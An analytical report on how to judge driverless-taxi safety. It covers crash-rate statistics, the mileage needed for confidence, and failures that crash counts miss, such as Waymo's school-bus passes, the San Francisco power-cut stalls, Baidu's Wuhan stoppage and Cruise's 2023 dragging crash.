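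### Zoox, Aurora and the Chinese operators

Most other programmes cannot yet be compared in this way, because the comparison needs a complete list of crashes, the miles driven in each area and a suitable human benchmark.

| Programme | Crashes | Miles | Human benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | SGO, with descriptions | By city and small area | Local, adjusted for where Waymo drives |
| Tesla driverless taxis | SGO, with descriptions since May 2026 | Occasional totals | Tesla's estimate from police data |
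| Tesla FSD (Supervised) | SGO, more serious crashes only | Totals by type of road | Manually driven Teslas; estimated US average |
| Zoox | SGO, with descriptions | Test miles in California | – |
| Baidu, Pony.ai and WeRide in China | Outside the SGO | – | – |

A dash stands for missing data. Zoox's crash reports are as detailed as Waymo's, but its California mileage comes from testing, much of it with a safety driver. Dividing the passenger service's crashes by those miles would give a meaningless rate. If Zoox published its driverless miles by area, outsiders could make most of the comparison using Waymo's benchmark files, at least in the cities where both companies drive.

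Aurora's crash reports are public too, but a passenger-car benchmark for city streets does not suit a freight truck on a motorway. Trucks take longer to stop and do more damage in a crash, so Aurora needs a benchmark based on human truck drivers on the same routes.

The SGO applies only to American roads, so crashes in Wuhan or Beijing do not appear in its database. Pony.ai's 2021 crash is well documented because it happened in California. Total mileage or a low accident count from Baidu, Pony.ai or WeRide would allow a fair comparison only if it came with the definition of an accident and a crash rate for human drivers on the same streets. American benchmarks cannot replace that local rate, because even within the United States the human injury-crash rate in San Francisco is more than three times that in Phoenix.

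## How many miles are enough?

A taxi fleet that has never injured anyone may be very safe, or it may not have driven far enough to tell. The number of miles needed depends mainly on how rare the type of harm is. Deaths are much rarer than injuries, so a few million miles can show a lot about a fleet's injury rate but almost nothing about its death rate.

### The zero-event rule

Suppose a fleet has injury crashes at random, at an average rate of r per mile. Its chance of driving n miles without one is about e^(−rn), so a long clean record becomes less likely as r rises. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which the fleet would have only a 5% chance of a record that clean:

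e^(−rn) = 0.05, so rn ≈ 3 and r ≈ 3/n

After one million miles without an injury crash, the 95% upper limit on a fleet's injury-crash rate is three per million miles, though the real rate may be far lower. As Zhao and colleagues explain, this means that a fleet with a rate above the limit would have had at most a 5% chance of driving that far without one. It does not mean that there is a 95% probability that the real rate is below the limit.

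Waymo lists 100% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers in Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, because it has had none in any of them. Over the same distances, human drivers would be expected to have about ten in Los Angeles, between three and four in Austin and two in Atlanta. Human drivers' chance of having none would be less than one in 10,000 in Los Angeles, about 3% in Austin and about 15% in Atlanta. The Atlanta result could easily be luck, although the percentage reduction is the same in all three cities.

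In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, an American research institute, asked how far self-driving cars would have to go to match human drivers on deaths. Americans were dying in crashes at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. To bring the upper limit down to that rate, a fleet needs

3 ÷ (1.09 ÷ 100 million) ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death. No developer had then logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would have needed more than 12 years, and *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, a news article about the study, wrote of hundreds of years of testing. Waymo now drives 275 million miles in about 16 months.

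The figure of 275 million miles is inexact because it depends on what is counted. Driverless Future, a website about self-driving cars, objected that RAND had counted deaths when it should have counted fatal crashes, since one crash can kill several people. That correction raises the requirement to about 290 million miles. But a fatal crash can also involve several vehicles, and a fleet's record includes every crash that any of its cars is in. If the average fatal crash involved 1.5 vehicles, the requirement would fall to about 190 million miles.

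### What Waymo's record shows about deaths

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million driverless miles by the end of June 2026. Waymo said that month that they were driving more than four million miles a week. At that rate, the total would have passed RAND's figure in early July and probably reached about 360 million by the start of December.

RAND's calculation doesn't apply directly, though, because it assumes a record without deaths. Waymo had three crashes up to June that seriously injured or killed someone, two in the San Francisco Bay Area and one in Phoenix. The company does not publish a separate count of fatal crashes, but at least one crash involving a driverless Waymo was fatal. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in one of the others. The Waymo was standing still, but RAND's human death rate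 also includes deaths the driver did nothing to cause.

Each fatal crash raises the upper limit and the distance needed to bring it back down.

| Fatal crashes | 95% upper limit after 271.3 million miles | Total miles needed to bring the limit down to 1.09 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 per 100 million miles | 275 million |
| 1 | 1.7 | 435 million |
| 2 | 2.3 | 578 million |
| 3 | 2.9 | 711 million |

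At the national rate, about three people would have died over the distance Waymo had driven by June. If Waymo had only one fatal crash, that would be weak evidence that it is safer than the average American driver, because a fleet no safer than that driver would have one or none about one time in five. The national rate is also a poor benchmark because it includes rural roads and motorways. Waymo has published benchmarks for fatal crashes in the areas where it operates, but says it has not driven far enough to use them.

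Indirect evidence gives good reason to expect fewer deaths. Waymo has 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than the human benchmark, and if the same share of them is fatal as for human drivers, it also has about 95% fewer deaths. That share could be higher if, for example, a system rarely crashed but failed to brake at all when it did. Waymo's system also can't drive drunk, and the company designed it not to speed. Waymo simulated real fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, with its system replacing one of the drivers. The system avoided every crash that the replaced driver had started and 82% of those that someone else had started.

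The number of miles that would be needed to prove directly that self-driving cars are safer depends on how much safer they are. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) lists earlier estimates of five billion miles to demonstrate a 20% improvement in the death rate (RAND) and 30 billion for a 99.9% improvement (Mobileye). It criticises these estimates for using the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when there are only a few crashes, and proposes a method for records with up to ten fatal crashes.

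The calculation behind the table above, which suits small counts, gives more encouraging results for large improvements. After a billion miles, a fleet whose true death rate was half the human rate would have a roughly even chance of demonstrating that it was safer. If its rate were 80% lower, it would have about a three-in-four chance after 435 million miles. Waymo could therefore have a convincing result within a few years, if its advantage in deaths is as large as its advantage in injuries.

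Nearly all the uncertainty in comparing Waymo with human drivers comes from the small number of crashes in Waymo's fleet. It matters little that Americans drive trillions of miles a year and Waymo only hundreds of millions. Waymo tested this with its airbag crashes and found that enlarging the human benchmark beyond 100 million miles barely changed the confidence interval.

### Testing Tesla's claims

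Tesla's driverless fleet is much newer, so its announcements need the same check. The table uses Waymo's benchmarks for human drivers in Austin, which are 3.25 injury crashes and 0.17 serious-injury crashes per million miles.

| Tesla's driverless miles | Event | Expected from human drivers | Chance that human drivers would have none | 95% upper limit if Tesla had none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 380,000 (July 2026) | Injury crash | 1.2 | 29% | 7.9 per million miles |
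| 3.1 million (October 2026) | Injury crash | 10.1 | Less than 0.01% | 0.97 |
| 3.1 million (October 2026) | Serious-injury crash | 0.5 | 59% | 0.97 |

Fox Business reported in July that Tesla's taxis had had "zero notable incidents". Even if that meant no injuries at all, average human drivers would have matched that record over the same distance more than a quarter of the time. The upper limit on Tesla's injury rate was more than twice the human rate, so the announcement was no evidence that the taxis were safer than human drivers.

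The October report is much stronger evidence, because a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would almost never drive 3.1 million miles without an injury. The result also holds under some pessimistic corrections. Counting the passenger's alleged injury in Dallas raises the upper limit to 1.5 per million miles. If we also excluded a third of the miles, on the assumption that they came from Californian cars with a driver at the wheel, the limit would be 2.3. That is still below both Waymo's benchmark for Austin and the 2.9 that Tesla's own estimate for human drivers implies.

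Two other problems are harder to quantify. According to DoNews, the service's extended hours were 6 a.m. to midnight, so the taxis missed the more dangerous early hours, which the benchmark includes. Tesla also chooses when to publish, whereas the zero-event rule assumes that a company decides beforehand when to stop counting and what to count. If Tesla would have delayed its report after a bad week, a clean report is weaker evidence than it appears in the table. Waymo updates its figures on a regular schedule, which makes it harder to time a report around good results.

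Tesla's results do not show whether its taxis are as safe as Waymo's. A fleet with Waymo's rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles would average about two in 3.1 million miles, with about a one-in-eight chance of having none. Tesla would need about 4.5 million miles without an injury crash to bring the upper limit on its injury-crash rate below Waymo's rate. It may have driven that far by now, but nobody can repeat the test because the December total that Kothari reports came without an injury count or a separate figure for driverless miles.

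The lack of serious injuries is almost no evidence of how Tesla compares with human drivers, who would more often than not have had none over the same distance. Tesla would need to drive about 18 million miles without a serious injury to bring the upper limit on its serious-injury rate down to the human rate. At the national death rate, 0.03 deaths would be expected over the distance Tesla has driven so far.

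### What can evidence from before the road add?

No company has had statistical proof of its death rate before starting driverless service. EVXL reports that Waymo documented more than 13 million test miles in California before it received its permit for commercial driverless service in the state. Even if no one had died in those 13 million miles, the death rate could still have been as high as 23 per 100 million miles, about 21 times the national rate. Waymo and the regulators had to rely on other evidence as well, such as the system's design and tests of its parts.

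Bayesian statistics can combine such evidence with miles driven. An assessor starts with a prior, which describes how likely each possible death rate seemed before road testing, and updates it as the miles accumulate. But nobody knows enough to assign a probability to every possible rate, as a full prior requires. If a fleet has had no deaths, the answer depends heavily on the probabilities the assessor made up to fill the gaps.

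Zhao and colleagues avoid this with a method called conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor makes only a limited statement, such as "I am 90% confident that this car is at least 100 times safer than human drivers." Of all the priors that fit this statement, the method uses the one that gives the least favourable result.

For a record without deaths, the worst case is simple. There is a 90% chance that the car is exactly 100 times safer than human drivers, and a 10% chance that it is just barely more dangerous than they are. The odds that the car is safe enough therefore start at 9 to 1. To reach 95% confidence they have to rise to 19 to 1, so the road test must multiply them by 19/9, or about 2.1. Each mile without a death shifts the odds slightly, because the worse car would be more likely to have killed someone by then. The number of miles needed is

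ln(19/9) ÷ (human death rate − target death rate) ≈ 69 million

which is a quarter of RAND's figure. An assessor who starts with only 10% confidence has odds of 1 to 9, which the miles must multiply by 171. That takes 476 million miles. Starting at 50% gives 273 million, almost the same as RAND's answer.

The required mileage depends heavily on the starting confidence. Someone who is already 95% confident needs no miles, so a company could lower the requirement as far as it liked by overstating its confidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing that confidence on how often similar systems that passed similar checks later turned out to be safe. Driverless cars have few predecessors with long records, so this rate is hard to defend. Zhao and colleagues are more hopeful about simple safety subsystems, such as one that only stops the car, because engineers can verify those by established methods.

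With 90% starting confidence, a single death raises the mileage required by the same formula from 69 million to about 1.6 billion. The assessor's statement allows for an almost perfect car, which would almost never be in a fatal crash, so in the worst case one death is very strong evidence that the car is the dangerous kind. This is probably too harsh on a fleet like Waymo's, because another driver's speeding can cause a death that no system could have prevented. A fairer calculation would need a more realistic limit on how safe any car can be among human drivers.

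### Limiting the harm while the miles build up

Only driving can produce the missing evidence, so a company has to put some people at risk to get it. It can limit how many by expanding in stages. After n miles without an injury crash, the upper limit on the injury crash rate is 3/n per mile. Even if the real rate is that high, the company should expect only about three injury crashes in the next n miles. Doubling the total mileage at each stage keeps that number at three, however large the fleet becomes. Increasing the total tenfold in one stage raises it to 27.

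Tesla's total driverless miles grew about eightfold between July and October, while Waymo's grew by less than a quarter between the end of March and the end of June. Tesla's record of no injury crashes in July was compatible with a rate of 7.9 per million miles. At that rate, the next 2.7 million miles would have brought about 21 injury crashes, but there was at most one. Tesla may have had good private reasons to expect so few, but its published miles did not justify that confidence at the time.

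Stages also limit the harm from software faults, because an update can put the same fault in every car at once. Suppose a fault causes one injury crash per million miles, and the company needs a week after the first crash to find and fix the fault. A fleet driving four million miles a week would have about four more crashes in that time. If the company had first given the update to a fortieth of its cars, it would probably have had no more crashes that week.

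Staged expansion is less good at revealing the risk of deaths. Even a dangerous fleet may drive tens of millions of miles before its first fatal crash, and by then the fleet may already be large. Companies therefore have to treat less serious crashes as a warning, which works only if the faults that kill people cause these crashes first.

### Do old miles count for a new version?

All of these calculations assume that the fleet stays the same, but developers keep changing the software, the vehicles and the roads they use. The assumption is still useful as a first check. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list post of December 2025, one of Zhao's co-authors argues that testing a claim under ideal, unchanging conditions helps to expose overoptimism. Tesla's July claim would have failed even that check.

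Waymo combines the miles driven by all its software versions. It defends this by pointing out that studies of automatic emergency braking often combine several manufacturers' systems, that smaller groups of miles give less certain results, and that recent driving makes up a growing share of the total. Combining the miles is reasonable for measuring Waymo's effect on road safety so far, but someone deciding whether to release next month's software needs to know how safe that version is.

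Waymo's fleet now drives enough miles to reveal a large rise in its injury rate quickly. In a typical week of four million miles, human drivers would have about 15 injury crashes and Waymo about three. If a fleet-wide update made Waymo's cars as dangerous as human drivers, this would be obvious within a week or so. An update that doubled Waymo's usual injury rate would probably stand out after about a month. For deaths, however, Waymo would have to run one version unchanged for 16 months, without a death, to reach RAND's 275 million miles.

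Zhao and colleagues calculated how much of an old version's record can carry over to a new one. In their example, the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, just enough for 95% confidence that it is at least as safe as human drivers.

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles without a death needed for the new version |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | 19 million |
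| 80% | 170 million |

A 1% doubt about the update requires 19 million miles of driving. With a 20% doubt, the new version needs more miles than the old one did from scratch, because the assessor had a strong reason to trust the old version's design and now has only a weaker belief that the new one is at least as good. If the same checks on the design apply to the new version, the assessor can start again with 90% confidence and needs only 69 million miles. The same figures apply when a company moves an unchanged car to a new city.

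The problem is worse because crash risk varies so much between roads. Suppose a company's taxis crash once per million miles on ordinary streets and ten times per million in roadworks. If roadworks make up 1% of their driving, they average 1.09 crashes per million miles. If the company expands to routes where roadworks make up 10%, the average rises to 1.9, although the software hasn't changed.

A developer can predict how often its cars will crash in a new area if it knows how often each kind of hazard occurs there and how often its system fails to handle each kind. In *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections*, Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2025) divide driving into eight states, by whether the car is at an intersection, whether it is going faster than 15 metres per second (34 mph), and whether it has to brake for a hazard. In their model, an accident begins when the car overlooks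 a hazard, notices it too late or handles it badly. They used recordings of human driving to estimate how often cars move between the states. For a new area, a developer could keep the system's failure rate for each kind of hazard and change only how often each kind occurs. But the model includes only one kind of hazard, which always requires braking, so it couldn't predict how a car would respond to a closed lane it had to leave.

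A new vehicle can also change the risk, because its cameras sit in different places and it brakes and turns differently. Kothari reports that Tesla's ten million miles include both Model Y and Cybercab driving. Few Cybercabs were on the road before October, so most of the 3.1 million miles in that month's report probably came from Model Ys. Those Model Y miles are good evidence about the software the two vehicles share, but weaker evidence about the Cybercab itself.

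Waymo argues that its safety process carries over from one version of its driving system to the next, and from one city to another. It puts every new version through the same safety review, and good results on the road give it more confidence in that review. The results from its five cities support this. Human injury-crash rates there range from 1.95 to 6.71 per million miles, while Waymo's range only from 0.52 to 0.86. Software adapted only to the streets of Phoenix would be unlikely to do so well in San Francisco.

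However, all of those results come from city streets. Waymo's repeated trouble with freeway construction zones shows that success on city streets did not carry over to every kind of road.

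## Which failures do crash rates miss?

The three Waymos that drove into a closed section of freeway on 5 November 2026 didn't hit anything, so the incident didn't add to the company's crash rate. According to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, Waymo had already reported more than a dozen such incursions in June. eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* puts the resulting recall at 3,871 cars.

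A crash rate misses dangerous driving that happens not to end in a collision. It also misses harm that involves no collision, such as a delayed ambulance. Because it is an average over many miles, it can hide an evening when a hundred cars fail at the same time.

### Illegal passes of school buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, because children may be crossing. On 22 September 2025 a driverless Waymo in Atlanta stopped for one, then drove round the front of the bus and along its side, close to students getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation that October. In *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), it noted that Waymo was driving about two million miles a week and judged that similar incidents had very likely happened before.

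Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). It designs its cars not to hold up buses and other priority vehicles. A software release of 20 August, which reached most of the fleet by mid-September, changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. After that, a car that had detected a school bus and stopped for it, as the law requires, sometimes calculated that it was in the way and drove on to clear the road.

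Waymo's engineers identified the fault in October and updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. The company knew of 12 citations linked to the fault and no collisions. However, 12 illegal passes without a collision show only, with 95% confidence, that the risk of a collision was below about 22% per pass. The real risk was surely far lower, because the cars could still detect a child and brake. But even if one pass in a thousand injured someone, Waymo would probably make hundreds of illegal passes before an injury appeared in its crash data.

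The violations continued after the update. By early December, Austin's school district had videos of 20 illegal passes since the start of term in August, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo to file voluntary software recall regarding self-driving cars*. The district asked Waymo to stop driving around pick-up and drop-off times, but Waymo disagreed with the district's assessment of the risk and declined, according to WSMV's *Self-driving Waymo vehicles repeatedly passed stopped school buses, officials say* (2025). By mid-January the count had reached 24, according to Ekbatani's *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (2026). Schools had closed for the winter holidays in between, so the pace had hardly slowed.

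At least one of the later cases had a different cause. On 12 January 2026 an empty Waymo in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) also reports that five other vehicles passed the same bus, and that the Waymo was the first to stop. The agent worked in the United States, so the complaint about remote staff with foreign licences doesn't apply here.

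NHTSA is now examining whether the recall fixed the problem. On 9 November 2026 it opened a query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles and said most of the incidents had happened after Waymo finished the update (Reuters, *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026). Waymo says it has had no school-bus citation since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026). This suggests later changes helped, though schools were closed for part of that time and not every violation leads to a citation.

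Waymo also said after the November update that its cars handled school buses better than human drivers do. The behaviour of other drivers in Austin makes this plausible, but to check it, outsiders would need to know how many stopped school buses Waymo's cars encountered and how many they passed. Total mileage is a poor substitute because most miles include no school bus.

### Blocked streets and emergency crews

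A driverless car that stops and blocks the road can do harm without hitting anyone. In January 2023 San Francisco's county transportation authority asked the state to refuse Waymo permission for commercial service across the city. Its letter, quoted in the California State Assembly's hearing paper, listed emergency calls about driverless cars that had blocked lanes for minutes to hours. The reported stops were concentrated downtown, at junctions, and on streets with public transport or cycle routes. The authority thought most stops went unreported because many happened late at night, when few people were there to see them.

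City transport and fire officials had documented dozens of obstructions by August 2023, according to Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*. That month the state allowed Cruise, General Motors' self-driving company, to run a commercial service 24 hours a day. Within days, Cruise cars had blocked emergency crews and stalled at junctions, and one had collided with a fire engine. Cruise agreed to halve its fleet, which should have reduced the number of obstructions but did not correct their causes.

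*China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch* (Gioino, 2026) describes similar cases in which a Waymo drove past police cars into a crime scene in Atlanta in February 2026 and another blocked ambulances in Austin that March while police were responding to a gunman. Nobody can calculate a failure rate from such reports without knowing how many emergency scenes the cars pass without trouble.

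Reducing crashes can also increase obstruction. If a company programs its cars to stop whenever the software's confidence is low, they will probably have fewer serious crashes but block more streets. A comparison based only on crashes would rank the company higher without counting the blocked streets.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dead lights that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But the cars sometimes send remote staff a request for confirmation before crossing, a precaution that dates from Waymo's early deployment. With so many lights out, the requests piled up, and the waiting cars added to the traffic jams.

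The Assembly's paper counts 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, reports more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but Gioino puts Waymo's fleet there at 800 to 1,000 cars, so the figure must refer to stops, with some cars stopping several times.

People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. Waymo's cars delayed one ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the power cut. City dispatchers phoned Waymo 31 times to get cars moved and spent 53 minutes on hold during one call. Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs the city's emergency department, later complained that its crews were becoming "a default roadside assistance for these vehicles".

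A support team that copes easily on normal days can fail suddenly. Suppose, as a simple model, that 800 cars share 70 remote staff, who take half a minute to answer each request and so can answer at most 140 a minute. If each car asks for help once an hour, about seven staff are busy and the cars hardly wait. If each car instead needs an answer after every two minutes of driving, the staff can't keep up, and each car waits more than three minutes for its turn every time it asks. The cars drive no worse than before, and their record from ordinary days would not have predicted the jam.

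Waymo has since given its cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions with fewer checks. This should shorten the queue for human checks, but it also removes some of them when junctions are at their most confusing. Waymo also told the city that it had increased training for its emergency hotline staff and set up a system for prioritising problems. It declined to say how long its disabled cars had blocked traffic, so outsiders have no good baseline for judging its performance in the next power cut.

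### The stoppage in Wuhan

A larger fault of this kind hit Baidu's Apollo Go on 31 March 2026. Starting at 8:57 p.m., its cars stopped in the middle of roads across Wuhan, where Baidu had more than 1,000 in late 2024 (Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026)). A traffic officer cited in Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) said at least 100 cars were affected.

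One passenger spent nearly two hours on what should have been a 20-minute trip, much of it stuck on an elevated ring road. Wang (2026) reports in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* that he could open the doors but stayed inside because traffic was passing close by. Other vehicles rear-ended some of the stopped taxis, though police reported no injuries.

凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), published in July, attributes the Wuhan stoppage to a lost connection with Baidu's cloud platform, which made the cars stop where they were. Zhu Xichan of Tongji University also thought a communications failure was more likely than a fault in the driving software. The explanation is plausible, but Baidu had not published the cause or its corrections by September, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

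SAE accepts stopping in the lane as a minimal risk condition, so each car may have done all that Level 4 requires. This may be acceptable for one taxi on a quiet street, but a hundred taxis stopping on busy main roads were a hazard to other traffic.

Baidu suspended its service in Wuhan and resumed it in August in suburban districts with simpler roads. The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026) reports that China stopped issuing new permits for driverless cars in April. It has since started issuing them again in some cities (AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China resumes issuing robo-taxi permits after safety review*). A draft national standard completed in June would require cars to handle a lost connection safely on their own.

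Baidu reports more than 240 million driverless kilometres (about 150 million miles) up to mid-2026. In November its founder, Robin Li, said Apollo Go's safety record was about ten times better than human drivers' (Gasgoo's *Robin Li states at APEC that Apollo Go's safety record is approximately* (2026)). Even if that is true of crashes, it doesn't show that Baidu's cars can now lose their connection without blocking a road.

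### The Cruise crash of October 2023

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and fled. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which also hit her and stopped. The car then moved off again with her underneath and dragged her 20 feet. Cruise later traced this to software that had misclassified the collision as a side impact and therefore directed the car to pull out of traffic.

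Baidu's cars should have pulled over in Wuhan, but here pulling over caused further injury because the system had misjudged what had just happened. No fixed rule about where to stop would have been right in both cities.

California's DMV took away Cruise's driverless permits that month, after claims that Cruise had shown officials only the part of its crash video before the dragging. Cruise maintained that it had shown the whole video. But its first crash reports to NHTSA left out the dragging, and in 2024 it agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty for the omission. Cruise never regained permission to run cars without a human driver in California. General Motors stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024 and now uses the technology in Super Cruise, its driver-assistance system.

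If another driver starts a crash and a self-driving car then drags a trapped pedestrian, crash statistics count a single injury crash started by the other driver. Two fleets could therefore have the same injury-crash rate even if one fleet's cars would always drag a trapped pedestrian and the other's never would.

More driving would probably not have exposed the fault in time either. If a pedestrian ended up under a taxi once in 50 million miles, a fleet would have about a 90% chance of driving five million miles without encountering the situation. Engineers could have tested the software's response much sooner by placing a dummy under a car on a closed course, but only if they had thought of the situation. Mileage totals also don't measure whether a company will tell regulators everything it knows after a crash.

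### California's immobilisation reports

Before 2026, California's DMV learned about stranded cars only from social media and the news. Its new rules require companies to report each immobilisation, when a driverless car stops in an active traffic lane, can't continue, and has to be retrieved or driven away by a person at the scene or a remote driver.

The report must give the speed limit, how many minutes passed before someone drove the car, and what the company tried first. It must also state whether the car blocked an emergency vehicle, interfered with an emergency scene or stopped on rail tracks, and whether several of the company's cars were immobilised at the same time. Recording simultaneous immobilisations should make fleet-wide faults much easier to find. Reporting began recently, so any figures cover a few months at most.

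The definition leaves out most of what happened in the power cut. People retrieved the car in at least 63 of the 1,593 long stops, or about 4%. A car that blocked a junction for ten minutes and then continued after remote staff responded would not count.

The rule also treats companies differently depending on their remote support. A company has to report an immobilisation if a remote worker drives a stuck car out of a traffic lane, as Tesla allows, but not if the car makes the same move itself after receiving advice, as a Waymo does. Counting every stop of more than two minutes in a traffic lane, excluding ordinary queues, would measure obstruction better.

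These reports also omit school-bus violations. Police can now issue the company a notice for a violation, but the law sets no penalty. In *Driverless cars can now get citations* (Rodriguez, 2026), Phil Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies self-driving safety, says that a fine of several hundred dollars would mean little to a big company and that the important thing is what happens as a result of the notices.

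### Are these failures small beside the injuries avoided?

Waymo called the November freeway episodes "largely isolated incidents" and pointed to its crash record, which is a strong defence of the fleet as a whole. Up to June 2026, Waymo had 841 fewer injury crashes than expected from the human benchmark. A single fault would cancel that advantage only if it caused an injury crash in about half of the roughly 1,600 cars Waymo has on the road at once. One delayed ambulance can lead to a death, but nothing known about these incidents suggests harm close to that scale.

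The defence is weaker for other companies, because Tesla's driverless record is still short and outsiders lack the data to judge Baidu's. It also doesn't cover Waymo's freeway driving, because the 841 figure comes entirely from other roads.

Rare failures are also less reassuring when they happen together. All 1,593 long stops came on one day, when fire crews badly needed clear streets. Spread evenly over a year, they would have come to about four a day and disrupted San Francisco very little. As Koopman said after the power cut, "If you have thousands of robotaxis that stop, you have a problem." A bigger fleet would make such a day worse unless the company added support staff or its cars needed less help.

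Waymo's ability to repair a whole fleet is an advantage. It updated 3,067 cars in 12 days, and nobody could retrain 3,000 human drivers that quickly. But a fleet-wide update had introduced the school-bus fault a few weeks earlier, and the repair did not prevent a remote worker's mistake in January. Waymo's earlier corrections for freeway construction zones did not last.

Waymo could have dealt with these failures and kept most of its safety benefit. Austin's schools had asked it only to stay off the roads around pick-up and drop-off times. If Waymo had done so until it had evidence that the update worked, it would have lost a few hours of service on school days.

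## How do developers and regulators decide that a system is ready?

Crash records and recalls come only after the cars are on the road, so someone first has to predict that a system will be safe without a driver. Several developers give their reasons for this prediction in a safety case.

### A safety case for one junction

A safety case consists of claims about the system, evidence such as test results, and arguments for why the evidence supports the claims. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) point out in a set of templates for autonomous systems that a claim such as "the system is adequately safe" is too vague to test. Engineers therefore divide it into narrower claims until evidence can support each one directly.

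Suppose a taxi has to cross a street where a parked lorry hides the traffic coming from the left. The claim is that the taxi can cross without pulling out in front of anyone. The argument is that it creeps forward, slowly enough to stop short of the traffic lane, until it can see far enough to cross safely. If it needs four seconds to clear the lane and cars on that street do 30 mph, it has to see about 54 metres.

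Evidence that a system is ready might include track tests of how far away the sensors detect a car behind an obstacle, simulations of many junctions with different parked vehicles, and recordings of how fast people drive on such streets.

A reviewer then looks for "defeaters", reasons to doubt a claim or the evidence for it. If some drivers do 45 mph, the taxi needs to see 80 metres. The sensors may detect cars at that distance but miss a cyclist. The developer can respond by collecting more evidence, making the taxi wait for a longer view, or keeping it away from junctions where it can never see far enough. Avoiding those junctions makes the claim true by changing a deployment assumption, without improving the driving.

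Crossing vehicles hidden from view are a realistic danger. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) describes two simulated collisions with such vehicles, and in one of them the Waymo had too little time to slow down much.

Oil companies, railways and the nuclear industry used safety cases before carmakers did. UL 4600, the main standard for self-driving vehicles, dates from 2020. According to *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (Loba, Salem and colleagues, 2025), it gives criteria for judging a safety case but no process for building one. Two companies can therefore both follow UL 4600 and still require very different evidence.

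### How Waymo approves a release

Waymo holds a readiness review before it releases safety-relevant software, enters a new area or introduces a new vehicle, according to its *Safe to Deploy* (2025). *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes the twelve criteria that guide the review. Six mostly concern engineering work: hazard analysis, cybersecurity, checks that the system meets its requirements, bug handling, unresolved risks, and monitoring of cars in service. The other six concern how Waymo expects the cars to drive: avoiding collisions that other road users start, the overall crash rate, blocking traffic, obeying road rules, behaviour near pedestrians and cyclists, and situations that could cause severe injuries.

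Waymo sets its targets before each review. The specialist in charge of each method writes a report, a steering committee of senior leaders makes a recommendation, and a Safety Board decides. The board can limit the fleet's mileage, divide that mileage between cities and release the software gradually. No criterion automatically outranks the others, though single events have blocked releases.

Favarò and colleagues, who all work at Waymo, leave out the numerical targets for readiness. They argue that industry and regulators must first agree on what to measure. Outsiders therefore know what Waymo examines but not how good a result has to be.

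The criteria, including the one on obeying road rules, were already public when Waymo released the software that introduced the school-bus fault. Presumably the tests did not include the situation that the cars mishandled, or included it too rarely to affect the results.

### The attentive driver as a benchmark

For collisions that another road user starts, Waymo compares its system with NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes on conflict"), a model of a driver who is sober and already looking at the danger. Waymo's engineers based the model's reaction times on recordings of human drivers whose eyes were on the road. No real driver always meets this standard, because everyone looks away occasionally.

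*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes Waymo's method for testing collision avoidance. Staff stage a conflict on a test track, such as a car cutting across the taxi's path, and record what the sensors detect. Engineers can then change the other car's speed or position to make the conflict more dangerous, and test each new software version on it in simulation. When a conflict would be too dangerous to stage, they build the simulated scene from scratch.

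Waymo runs the NIEON driver model through the same scenes. It simulates braking alone, swerving left and swerving right, and counts the best outcome. This makes the benchmark harder to beat, because a real driver has to choose before knowing the result. Waymo's system passes if it has no more collisions and no more serious-injury events than the model within each group of similar conflicts. Waymo gives the model faster reactions in conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists, so the system has to do better there to pass.

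The comparison uses total crashes across all scenes. If the model crashes in 30 of 200 scenes, Waymo's system is also allowed to crash in 30, even if they are different scenes. It could fail some scenes that an attentive person would handle, provided it did better in others. Kusano and colleagues defend this by arguing that no system could beat the model in every variation.

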